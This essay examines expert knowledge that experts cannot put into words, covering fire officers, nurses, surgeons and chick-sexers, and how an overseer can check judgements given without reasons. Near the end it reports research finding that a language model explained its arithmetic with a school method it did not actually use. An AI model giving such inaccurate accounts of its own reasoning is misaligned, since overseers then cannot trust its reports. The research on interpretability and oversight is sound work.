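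The brothers could also point to failures. Arthur Samuel of IBM spent decades on a draughts program and kept bringing in strong players to improve it, but it never became a champion. Most expert-system companies went out of business. In about 1997 the brothers wrote that programs following masters' rules had never reached a master's level. The timing was unlucky, because in May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second. Its methods were explicit, but no human master plays that way.

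So the brothers were wrong that explicit procedures can never match an expert, though they may well have been right that experts don't follow such procedures themselves. It is more useful to an overseer that explicit procedures can sometimes match an expert, because the reasons she checks need not be the ones that produced the plan.

Explicit rules did much worse in perception. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, AI programs could reason before they could see, roughly the reverse of how babies develop, because people have no conscious theory of how they recognise a face and so had no rules to give the machine. Progress came from training on large collections of labelled examples. The column argues against using the same method where people have explicit knowledge, and cites a commercially approved melanoma detector that was easily misled by a surgeon's ink marks beside harmless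 moles.

### McDowell's objection

John McDowell thought that Hubert Dreyfus had drawn the wrong lesson from the speed of expert action. In a 2007 exchange in *Inquiry*, he agreed that skilled people often act without deliberating, but denied that their actions therefore involve no concepts or reasons. If you catch a frisbee on the spur of the moment, you do not think about how to move your hand, but unlike a dog making the same catch, you have a concept of what you are doing, which is catching *this*.

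Dreyfus's favourite counter-example was Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who could no longer make easy throws to first base when he had time to think about them. Dreyfus took this to show that thought disrupts expertise. McDowell replied that it shows only what happens when a player monitors his own movements, and leaves open whether concepts were involved when he was throwing well. The same reply applies to Polanyi's pianist, who freezes when he concentrates on his fingers.

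If McDowell is right, experts can honestly give reasons for actions they never deliberated over. A grandmaster could truthfully say that she moved the knight because it was under attack, and she would not be recalling a beginner's rule just to answer the question. But her answer helps an overseer only a little, because it leaves out why this move was better than other replies to the attack. A concept such as catching *this* is also of little use to someone who wasn't there. So an expert's knowledge can be entirely conceptual and still not break down into steps that an overseer could check.

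### One option at a time

Gary Klein, the psychologist who had sent Thorpe to Dreyfus's book, reached a related view by talking to fire officers. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews for the US Army with 26 officers who had an average of 23 years' experience. The researchers expected officers under time pressure to compare only two options instead of many. They thought this idea was radical, but it turned out to be too cautious. According to an account published by the USDA Forest Service, the officers said they had never made any decisions and simply followed procedures.

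Each interview took about two hours. An officer first described a difficult incident from beginning to end, and the interviewers then went back over it to build a timeline. At each decision point they asked what information he had, what else he could have done, and why he chose as he did. They pressed first for rules and comparisons and tried other descriptions only if that failed, to avoid leading officers into talking about intuition.

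The 32 incidents contained 156 decision points. At 127 of them, or 81 per cent, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and took the usual action for it. At another 11, he had to invent a course of action. At the remaining 18, just under 12 per cent, someone compared options. (Elsewhere the report gives 16 comparisons instead of 18.) Many of the comparisons came from a week-long fire at an oil pumping station, which was unlike anything the local crews had seen. Without that fire, 10 of 134 decisions involved a comparison.

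These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a decision. Klein and colleagues counted any point at which an alternative existed, but officers often could not think of one. Interviewers then asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes supplied the alternative themselves. By the report's count, more than one option came up at only 28 of the 156 points, and officers compared options at 16 of those 28. Fire officers may therefore compare options fairly often when they are aware of more than one.

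The study also relied on memories, which in four incidents were more than five years old. The researchers did not formally check whether different coders would classify the decisions alike, or study whether the decisions were correct. Klein and colleagues say the interviews are better for generating hypotheses than for proving them. But the pattern has since been found in other fields. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by Klein and Kahneman, a leading critic of expert intuition, mentions military command, system design and the management of offshore oil installations.

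Klein called his account the recognition-primed decision model. It has four steps.

1. The officer matches what he sees, hears and feels to a familiar type of situation.
2. The type brings with it goals to pursue, expectations about what will happen next, and a queue of likely actions with the most typical first.
3. He imagines carrying out the first action, unless the match is so good that he just does it.
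4. If the action works in his imagination, he adopts it. If it has a fault he can fix, he repairs it. Otherwise he drops it and imagines the next one.

One of the incidents shows the whole sequence, which took less than a minute. An officer arrived at a motorway bridge where a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a road sign while two of his crew held on to her. The usual tool was a harness that fastens at the front, but she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He imagined attaching the harness from behind and thought it would strain her back, which tests the next day confirmed. A second standard device, a strap, had the same problems. He then thought of the belt firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. It could go on from behind, so he sent for it.

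The belt failed because ladder belts fit sturdy firefighters in thick coats. The woman was slender, so she slipped through it and fell. Luckily, another crew had raised a ladder beneath her and caught her. The officer realised afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope.

### The part that can be told as a story

A listener could have found the point where the rescue went wrong. The officer had imagined the rescue from start to finish, with each event leading to the next, so he could have described it to a colleague, who might well have asked whether the belt would fit her. Asking that takes no special skill at recognition, and an overseer can ask the same kind of question about any plan whose steps the planner has imagined. Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem, which makes such questions more likely. In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed, and each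 member spends two minutes writing down why.

The matching is much harder to examine. In another incident, at a plastics factory, firefighters reported that part of the roof felt spongy. Their commander went up to check, because any roof can feel spongy to someone inexperienced. He agreed with them and ordered everyone off. According to Klein and colleagues, the feeling cannot be described, and people learn it only by walking on both spongy and solid roofs. A novice therefore cannot use a rule such as "If the roof is about to collapse, get out." The researchers looked for rules that a complete novice could safely apply regardless of context and found none, which supports the Dreyfus brothers.

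Sometimes the officer cannot even say what he noticed. One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the centre of the fire, but the water had less effect than he expected. He noticed that the house was very hot and unusually quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everybody out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He attributed his decision to a "sixth sense".

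Klein and colleagues attribute the firefighter's reaction to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of water, which normally go together. This is a good reason for leaving the house, one that anyone who knows about fires can check, and it may be what moved him. But the researchers supplied it, and he could not have given it to an overseer who asked at the time. Researchers have since developed better ways to recover such cues, with some success among nurses who detect infections in newborn babies.

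An expert who plans by recognition also has no ready answer when asked why he chose one plan over another. The officers mostly had not considered any alternatives. An expert who answers anyway has to come up with reasons afterwards. Those reasons will be a rationalisation, though the overseer may still be able to check them as an argument.

In the plan to open the Ridge line, the power-flow calculations correspond to the officer's imagined rescue, and the storm forecast corresponds to the match.

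### What a chess master recognises

Psychologists have learnt most about the matching from chess, where they can control exactly what the player sees. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly identified the most promising moves, while mediocre players often did not consider the best ones. Klein borrowed de Groot's idea of exploring one favoured option in depth.

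In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chess master, a good club player and a beginner a position from a real game for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. At the first attempt, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage vanished. His memory was better only for the kinds of arrangement that occur in games.

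In a second task, Chase and Simon timed the players as they copied a position while looking at it. Players placed several pieces in quick succession, paused, and then placed several more. The pieces in a burst tended to be related, for example because one defended another or they stood close together. Chase and Simon called these groups chunks. Kahneman and Klein report that Chase and Simon estimated that a master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 such patterns.

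The study tested three people, and later research found that masters keep a small advantage even with random positions. But the study still shows that recognition has parts, and that an experimenter can find some of them by timing the player, without relying on the player's own account. Someone other than the expert can therefore articulate part of what the expert recognizes.

It also suggests why a full account would not help an overseer much. Every pattern could in principle be put into words, but checking 50,000 of them at one minute each would take more than 800 hours, and the overseer would then have to decide which ones applied to the position on the board.

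Stuart Dreyfus accepts similarly large numbers but not the chunk explanation. He describes experts as distinguishing among some 100,000 types of position, and denies that brain scans show grandmasters retrieving stored chunks. If he is right, a list of chunks would describe the master's behaviour but not how she produces it. That could still be enough for an overseer who only wants to know whether the move is good.

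### When to trust a judgement that comes without reasons

Klein admired experts, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition misled people. They expected to disagree when they began working together, but found they had similar views about when to trust an expert's intuition. Both accepted Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory, which supplies the answer.

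Kahneman and Klein derive two conditions from this. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues indicate what will happen, and the person must have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Fires and sick babies meet the first condition fairly well, since there are usually signs that a building is about to collapse. Share prices do not, because traders have already acted on any public information that would predict them. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players lose many hands they played well, but good play improves their results over time. Long-term political forecasting fails so badly that Kahneman and Klein treat it as impossible. In Philip Tetlock's research, experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

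Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his suspicions by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

Confidence is not one of the conditions that make an expert's intuition reliable. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and after each interview he felt sure he knew how the candidate would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that people feel confident when their information fits together, even if the information is poor. A correct intuition feels the same as a mistaken one, so an expert's certainty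 gives an overseer very little evidence that the expert is right.

The same goes for the Dreyfus brothers' ballistics expert, whose experience and lack of doubt they thought a jury should value above his arguments. An examiner working on real crimes seldom finds out whether he was right, so he may have learned less from thousands of bullets than he thinks. In 2016 a council of scientific advisers to the US president found only one properly designed study of how accurate firearms examiners are. The expert's certainty is therefore a poor guide to his skill, though the brothers were right that his reasons might be a poor guide too.

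These conditions let someone assess a judgement without hearing the reasons for it. They concern the sort of world the judge works in and the chance she has had to learn about it. The grid operators could apply them to the storm forecaster. Its network trained on several thousand storms, and the record of which lines broke is clear feedback, provided that crews did not inspect the lines they already suspected more carefully than the rest. The operators should also ask whether those storms included any like tonight's. Kahneman and Klein point out that expertise is usually patchy. Human weather forecasters, for example, predict ordinary rain better than they predict hail.

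Good answers would give the operators some grounds for relying on the forecaster, but like a good track record, they would not be reasons for tonight's forecast.

Kahneman and Klein say that for an intuition to be skilled, the cues behind it must be specifiable at least in principle, even if the expert does not know what they are. This counts against the idea that skill can be permanently inexplicable. Somebody could say what the officer in the quiet house was responding to, as Klein and colleagues tried to do. Outsiders can even specify an expert's cues with a formula. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales. On new patients, each formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated because, unlike the clinician,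 it consistently gave the same answer to the same case.

A formula with 11 weights is short enough to read. We have less reason to expect something so short from a system that is better than every human at a difficult forecast. Kahneman and Klein argue that people usually find simple, reliable cues if they get enough practice and good feedback, and that statistical methods have the largest advantage over people where the cues are weak and uncertain. Statistical methods also do better in very predictable tasks, but only because people's attention lapses. A superhuman storm forecaster may therefore owe much of its advantage to many faint cues, none of which means much alone. A complete and accurate list of those cues could still be useless to an operator with six hours to decide.

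## How much experts leave out, and how much can be recovered

Surgeons explain operations to trainees while they perform them, so researchers can count what an expert leaves out. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons at the University of Southern California while each taught a colonoscopy to a junior doctor. Their department regarded all three as outstanding teachers. The researchers asked the surgeons to think aloud and describe every step and decision as thoroughly as they could.

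An investigator then reviewed the films and questioned each surgeon about their actions and decisions. The team turned the answers into a list of 26 essential steps and a list of decisions, and scored the films against both. A surgeon could get credit for saying what to do, such as taking the scope past the bend near the spleen, without saying how.

| Surgeon | Steps: said what to do | Steps: said how to do it | Decisions described |
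|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Sullivan and colleagues think the surgeons had "literally lost access" to their knowledge because years of practice had made it automatic. Their own method counts against this, because the lists came from interviews with the same three surgeons. At least one of them could state each omitted item when asked the right question. Because the lists had no other source, the study could not have detected knowledge that none of the three could state. Some of the omitted items, such as medicating the patient and lubricating the scope, are things no surgeon forgets. A teacher who does these in front of a trainee may see no need to mention them.

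The percentages are rough, too. One analyst did all the scoring, and the team found no established list of steps to compare theirs with. They give the number of decisions as 14 in one place and 16 in another. With either total, a single decision changes a surgeon's score by six or seven percentage points.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar study of cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure in which a surgeon opens the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers again filmed three experts teaching, but this time they also interviewed three more surgeons and drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 steps. On average, the teachers left out 71 per cent of the items of clinical knowledge (10 of 14), 51 per cent of the actions (14 of 27) and 73 per cent of the decisions (3.6 of 5). They explained how to carry out an action only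 13 per cent of the time.

Together, those figures mean that the experts stated about 40 per cent of the list while teaching. When an interviewer asked them to recall the procedure, they stated 44 per cent, so the demands of teaching explain very little of what they left out. Structured questions raised the figure to 66 per cent. The average expert still left out about 15 of the 46 steps, which were presumably on the list because another surgeon had mentioned them.

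### Asking about one case at a time

The structured questions come from cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out what skilled people notice, know and decide. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes how a project usually runs. Analysts start with manuals and textbooks so they don't spend an expert's time on basic questions, such as what limestone is. They identify experts by career history, performance and colleagues' ratings. Then they watch people work, interview them, and build a model of their reasoning.

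The interviews are necessary because documents leave things out, sometimes deliberately. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the city centre buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch. She could easily explain this method, but nobody would have allowed it in an official procedure.

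Klein's research group developed the best-known interview technique, the critical decision method, from work like the interviews with fire officers. As in those interviews, the expert and interviewer build a timeline of one difficult incident and go back over it. Whenever the expert's view of the situation changed, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she was trying to achieve, and how the case compared with typical ones. The interviewer may then ask about other incidents, including some in which the expert was wrong.

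The method concentrates on unusual cases because experts handle routine ones too quickly to observe themselves. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) cites a study in which expert dermatologists recognised typical skin diseases faster than novices but were slower on atypical ones, where they had to reason step by step. Unusual cases therefore give experts more to report, but the reasoning they report may not be what they rely on in routine cases.

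Thinking aloud has a different weakness, which is that experts can state a judgment without explaining how they reached it. The National Research Council describes how the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld taught by talking through problems as he solved them in front of his students. To find how the roots of two related polynomials were connected, he tried simpler equations and looked for a pattern. His students could follow each move. But at one point he looked at a pair of roots, said he saw nothing there that would generalise, and moved on. He didn't explain how he could tell, though a student would have needed to make the same kind of judgment to use his strategy.

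### What the nurses had noticed

*Critical Decision Method* (1993) describes how Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the method with 17 experienced neonatal intensive care nurses. Some could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. When asked how, they cited intuition or gave vague descriptions. Going through particular incidents with them produced a list of 70 cues, 25 of which were not then in the medical and nursing literature. Some of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

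In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) did the same for necrotising enterocolitis, a disease in which part of a baby's bowel dies. It kills 20 to 40 per cent of the babies who get it. Early detection is critical, but almost every early sign also appears in babies who don't have the disease. The textbooks listed the signs without separating early ones from late ones. Militello interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses and five less experienced ones, asking each about a case she had suspected correctly, one she had suspected wrongly, and one she had missed.

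The nurses' strategy turned out to be short enough to write on a card. If a baby shows one or two early gut signs, such as a swelling belly, the nurse suspects the disease and watches for more signs. If two or more early gut signs appear alongside signs of infection, the nurse tells a doctor or the charge nurse. If any late sign appears, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, the nurse gets the doctor at once. An overseer could check whether a nurse had followed these rules, and check the rules themselves against hospital records.

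Militello did not do that second check. Her evidence is incidents the nurses described from memory, knowing how each had ended. She was surprised to find few differences between the two groups of nurses, and suggests that two years may be enough to learn the strategy. It's also possible that the interviews recovered what all competent nurses know and missed whatever makes the best ones better.

Christine Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon pooled 20 studies of training built on cognitive task analysis, in which interviewers draw out what experts know, in *Cognitive Task Analysis-Based Training* (2013). This training beat other training by about 0.87 standard deviations, enough to lift an average trainee above roughly 80 per cent of the comparison group. The benefit varied with the method and the setting. Some of it may also come from the extra work that goes into such courses, since Sullivan and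 colleagues cite an estimate that capturing one hour of expertise takes 30 to 35 hours. But it is hard to see how trainees could gain this much if the experts had made up the knowledge they gave interviewers.

### Chick-sexing in one minute

Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, quotes a professional chick-sexer saying of a difficult bird, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." The psychologist Irving Biederman, by contrast, looked now and then for almost two decades at a published set of 18 pictures of chicks' genitals and never worked out how the males differed from the females.

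He then read a newspaper article about Heimer Carlson, who had spent 50 years sexing 55 million chicks. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) describe watching Carlson at work, interviewing him, and asking him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. He circled a bump about the size of a pinhead. They compared the circled bumps and saw that the males' were convex and the females' were flat or concave. When they showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, he agreed that this was what to look for. Other sexers had already been calling males "round" and females "pointy".

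Biederman and Shiffrar fit their instructions for sexing chicks from pictures on one sheet of paper. Readers had to find the two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look at the swelling between or just above their ends. The chick was male if the swelling was round like a ball or a watermelon, and female if it was flat or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. Reading the sheet took about a minute.

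They tested it on 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chicks. Before any instruction, they classified 60.5 per cent of the 18 pictures correctly. Those who then read the sheet scored 84 per cent. Those who took the test again without it fell from 59 to 54 per cent, so practice alone did not help. Five professionals, who had done the job full-time for an average of 24 years, scored 72 per cent on the same pictures. The people who read the sheet also began to make mistakes on the same pictures as the professionals, and the correlation between the two groups' scores on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

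But a minute of instruction didn't make novices better than experts at sexing real chicks. The pictures came from a 1941 paper illustrating varieties of chick, many of them rare. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the scores by how common each variety is, the professionals rose to 84 per cent and the newly instructed novices to 90. On real birds, the professionals reported accuracies above 99 per cent, and hatcheries paid them by results, so they had good records. They can squeeze a live chick and watch the bump change shape, which they can't do with a photograph. One photograph made a female's bump look convex, and all five professionals got it wrong. Biederman and Shiffrar had also found their rule by studying the same 18 pictures they used in the test, so it would suit them.

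A sexer's pay can also depend on the last few percentage points of accuracy. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each chick sexed correctly and charged 35 cents for each mistake. A sexer would break even at 35 correct out of 36, or about 97 per cent, and one who was right 90 per cent of the time would owe the hatchery $2.60 for every hundred chicks. The professionals said it took them an average of 2.4 months to reach 95 per cent, and then years to learn the rare varieties. Biederman and Shiffrar suspected that an album of labelled pictures would shorten those years a great deal, but they didn't test it.

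Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that experts' failure to explain a skill doesn't mean it can't be explained. Carlson knew where to look, and two outsiders who couldn't sex chicks themselves put the skill into words. Horsey also argues that such experts always rely on separate features, even when they seem to take in the whole at once. His best evidence comes from reading. Most adults feel that they recognise a printed word at a glance, but if you ask them whether a word names a flower and then show them "rows", they often say yes, which suggests that they turn letters into sounds without noticing. This shows that feeling you see something whole is poor evidence about how you see it, though it doesn't prove that every skill works like reading, since writing is made of separate letters and birds are not.

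Birdwatchers use the word "jizz" for the overall look by which they identify a bird too far away for its features to be visible. Horsey reports that a crowd once gathered to see a wading bird whose jizz nobody recognised. When it came closer, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail.

### Reasons that the speaker made up

Research on ordinary people gives reason to doubt even what experts do say. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have made a difference, almost everyone denied it.

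In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then gave them the chosen picture and asked for reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap in the other one. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen did not have. The researchers call this choice blindness.

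An overseer who checks whether reasons are true would reject the shoppers' explanation, because one of four identical pairs of stockings cannot have the finest knit. But she would accept the explanation from people who cited the earrings in a photograph, because the woman in it really was wearing them. This mistake matters a great deal if she uses the reasons to predict how the person will choose next time, but less if she only wants to know whether the choice is good.

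In both experiments, people with no special skill made trivial choices between similar options. We can't assume that a nurse describing a sick baby is as unreliable as a shopper describing stockings. In *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues suggest that doctors' explanations of their decisions may be partly stories constructed afterwards to fit a valid line of reasoning. This is plausible, but it is an observation in a position paper, and they did not measure it.

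The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1980 that the accuracy of a report depends on what you ask for. In their view, people can describe what they are attending to fairly well, but start to invent when asked about causes they never attended to. If that is right, an interviewer should ask "What did you notice?" before "Why did you do it?", which is roughly what the critical decision method does. But the method's questioning is persistent, and an expert under pressure to name a cue may make one up. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the cue predicts anything.

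### When describing does harm

Giving reasons can also damage the judgement itself, although the best-known evidence for this has weakened. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a film of a bank robbery. Those who then spent five minutes describing the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than those who did something else. This effect, called verbal overshadowing, is relevant to Polanyi's claim that attending to clues disrupts our use of them.

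A large group of laboratories repeated the experiment in 2014, with the plan fixed in advance. When people described the robber straight after the film and saw the line-up 20 minutes later, describing him lowered the rate of correct identifications by only 4 percentage points. When they waited 20 minutes and described him just before the line-up, the rate fell by 16 points. The effect is therefore real, but smaller than the original figure and very sensitive to timing. Because every line-up included the robber, the results don't show whether describing him blurred people's memories or just made them more reluctant to pick anyone.

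An overseer can largely avoid this problem by asking for the judgement first, recording it, and only then asking for the reasons.

### How much the missing part is worth

What an expert leaves unsaid is sometimes worth very little, though the studies so far treat it as a loss. In Goldberg's study of clinicians who diagnosed patients from 11 test scores, a simple formula that imitated a clinician usually did better than the clinician. Robyn Dawes returned to those data in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). The clinicians' judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the true diagnosis, and the formulas imitating them had 0.31. Dawes then kept the direction of each score but chose its weight at random, and got 0.30. Giving every score equal weight produced 0.34, so the clinicians' subtle weighing of one score against another had added nothing.

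We can work out roughly what the formula missed. Split each judgement into the part that the formula reproduces and the remainder. If *m* is the correlation between the formula and the clinician, then, on the cases used to fit the formula,

clinician's accuracy = *m* × formula's accuracy + √(1 − *m*²) × remainder's accuracy

where each accuracy is a correlation with the truth. Suppose *m* is 0.8, so that the square root is 0.6. Then 0.28 = 0.8 × 0.31 + 0.6 × remainder's accuracy, which makes the remainder's accuracy about 0.05. In other words, the part of the clinicians' judgement that the formula could not express was almost entirely noise. If it had contained real insight, with an accuracy of 0.3, say, the clinicians would have scored about 0.43 and easily beaten their formulas.

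This does not extend to all expertise. Goldberg's clinicians had only 11 numbers to go on, so they couldn't notice anything the formula lacked. They were also not very good at the task. Chess masters are extremely good at theirs, and a weighted sum of a few features of the board would play terrible chess. Dawes thought that formulas depend on experts to decide what to measure and whether each measurement should raise or lower the prediction, which is the kind of knowledge interviewers recovered from the nurses. He was sceptical only about people's ability to combine the measurements.

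An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that the part of a judgement an expert cannot explain is the most valuable part. It might come from a faint signal that nobody has named yet, or it might come from poor sleep. She can find out which only by comparing the expert's judgements with results.

### What nobody managed to write down

Some of the recovered knowledge is less explicit than it looks. Militello's list of signs of infection includes "look of the baby". A new nurse can learn from this that the baby's appearance matters, but not what a sick baby looks like, so she will have to learn that beside the cots. No one could do a day's work at a hatchery with only Biederman and Shiffrar's sheet, because it leaves out everything that a sexer does with her hands. She has to open the vent with her thumbs and one finger, and judge the bump quickly because holding the chick this way puts it at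 risk.

Most of the knowledge these experts failed to explain could still be put into words, though. A surgeon who skipped a step could often supply it when questioned, or a colleague could. The nurses' intuition turned out to include dozens of cues with ordinary names, which they hadn't listed because nobody had asked them about one baby at a time.

The interviewers had two kinds of help that will not always be available. In the surgical studies, they could compare experts who had the same skill, and they knew a step was missing only because someone else had mentioned it. With the chicks and the babies, they could eventually find out who had been right. A storm forecaster that is better than any person has no human colleague to fill in what it omits, but its operators could still test any proposed cue against the record of which lines broke.

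## What AI systems know and what they can say about it

An AI system's skill can be only partly explainable, like that of the fire officer who could describe a rescue he had imagined but not how he recognised a dangerous roof. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, makes this point in *Limits to Legibility* using AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo combines a tree search with a neural network. The search tries a move, then a reply, then a reply to that, and anyone can look at the positions it passes through. The network estimates how promising a single position is. That estimate distils a huge number of games, and it is extremely hard to explain how it depends on any of them. Kulveit concludes that AlphaGo could show people part of its reasoning, but not the most important part.

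Even the search depends on the network. No program can follow every line of a Go game to the end, so AlphaGo uses the network's estimates to decide which lines to pursue and how good they look where it stops. An overseer could replay a line and agree that each move was sensible, but she would still have to take the verdict on the last position on trust. (Chess has the same problem. A line that ends in checkmate needs no further support, but one that ends with White slightly better does.)

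Kulveit imagines modifying AlphaGo so that it displays a few lines of play that agree with the network's estimate. These might convince a spectator but would tell her very little. Suppose Black wins 700 of the 1,000 continuations the program tries, and the program displays five of those wins. It could have found five wins just as easily if Black had won only 300. She would learn more by choosing the replies herself, since she might find one that refutes the move. But that would only test the estimate, and she still wouldn't know what in the network's training games had produced it.

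Refuting the displayed lines doesn't refute the estimate either, because the estimate was never based on them. Kulveit worries that people throw away good judgements when they lose arguments they made up to support them. He would rather they admit they are relying on a judgement they can't explain, and say what experience it draws on and how often similar judgements have been right. Kahneman and Klein ask for much the same information before they trust an expert's intuition.

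### Grandmaster chess without search

Researchers can measure how much chess skill the evaluation holds by itself by removing the search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games that people had played online and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict the resulting estimates, about 15 billion in all. To play, the program picks the legal move that the network rates highest, without trying out any replies.

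This program reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level, in fast online games against people. Such games suit a player of this kind, because human opponents have little time to calculate. The program also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, where it had to find every move of the solution. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it could not have done this from memory.

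Search still adds a lot. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between programs, including two well-known engines, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, with and without their search. The standard rating formula turns a difference in rating into an expected score, where a draw counts as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search | Expected score of the searching version |
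|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 | 94% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 | 93% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, against the Stockfish it learnt from | 2299 | 2711 | 91% |

The first two rows use the network that evaluates positions. AlphaZero also has a network that suggests moves directly, which scored only 1777 by itself. Kulveit remarks in a footnote that AlphaZero's later network plays without tree search. The network can do this, but AlphaZero normally searches and is far weaker when it doesn't.

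Other networks have since played strongly in the same way, and *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes the approach as having reached grandmaster level. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, give an example of what an evaluation can contain. In a fortress, the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, whatever the stronger side plays. A search might have to go through a very long series of aimless moves before showing that the stronger side can't make progress. Their network rated such a position as a draw and found the only move that preserved the draw.

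"Without search" means that the program around the chess network doesn't search, but the network itself might still look ahead. Researchers have looked for something like lookahead inside such networks, so we shouldn't assume that an evaluation is pure recognition.

Unusually, the network learnt from another program's estimates. Stockfish took the equivalent of about 24 years of computing time to produce them, and training compressed them into the network. Anyone who doubts one of the network's moves can therefore check the lines Stockfish calculates, although those also end in positions that a neural network has rated. The same judgement about a position can be largely explicit in one program and tacit in another. Operators who doubt the storm forecaster have no such program to consult, because the forecaster learnt from past storms, not from a system that calculates.

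### How a language model adds 36 and 59

A chess network outputs only ratings, but a language model can answer questions about how it reached a result. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, for 36 + 59, and compared its explanation of its method with the computation it had performed.

The researchers approximated the model with a more readable version made of features, each of which responds to a recognisable pattern, and traced which features activated which others. They found that the model added 36 and 59 using two parallel processes. One estimated the sum, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

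When the researchers asked the model how it had added the two numbers, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They say the model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learns to add through a separate process.

The same feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems, such as when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and had to predict the year, 1995. The journal began around 1960, so the year depends on the volume number. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. Nobody could have predicted this from an explanation of addition that describes carrying the 1.

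The model's explanation was a rationalisation. Carrying the 1 is a valid way to confirm that 95 is right, but it doesn't help predict which sums the model would get wrong.

### Words that a model is ready to say

Anthropic's researchers later developed a way to find which parts of a model's internal activity it can put into words, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026). A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, which each layer of the network updates in turn. The last layer's output determines which token the model produces next.

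The researchers nudged the numbers at an earlier layer and calculated how much this changed the final layer, both for the current word and for later ones. They averaged the effects over a thousand passages of text. Averaging matters because a nudge might happen to produce a word in one passage for reasons peculiar to it, and they wanted the nudges that make a word more likely in general. The result is a tool they call the Jacobian lens:

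word scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

Here *h* is the list of numbers at some layer, *J* is the average effect of that layer on the last one, and *W* converts the last layer into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. (The full version also rescales the numbers.) The highest-scoring words are those the model is most disposed to output, now or later. Typically about 25 of these word patterns are active at once. The J-space is the researchers' name for the part of the model's activity that such combinations can express.

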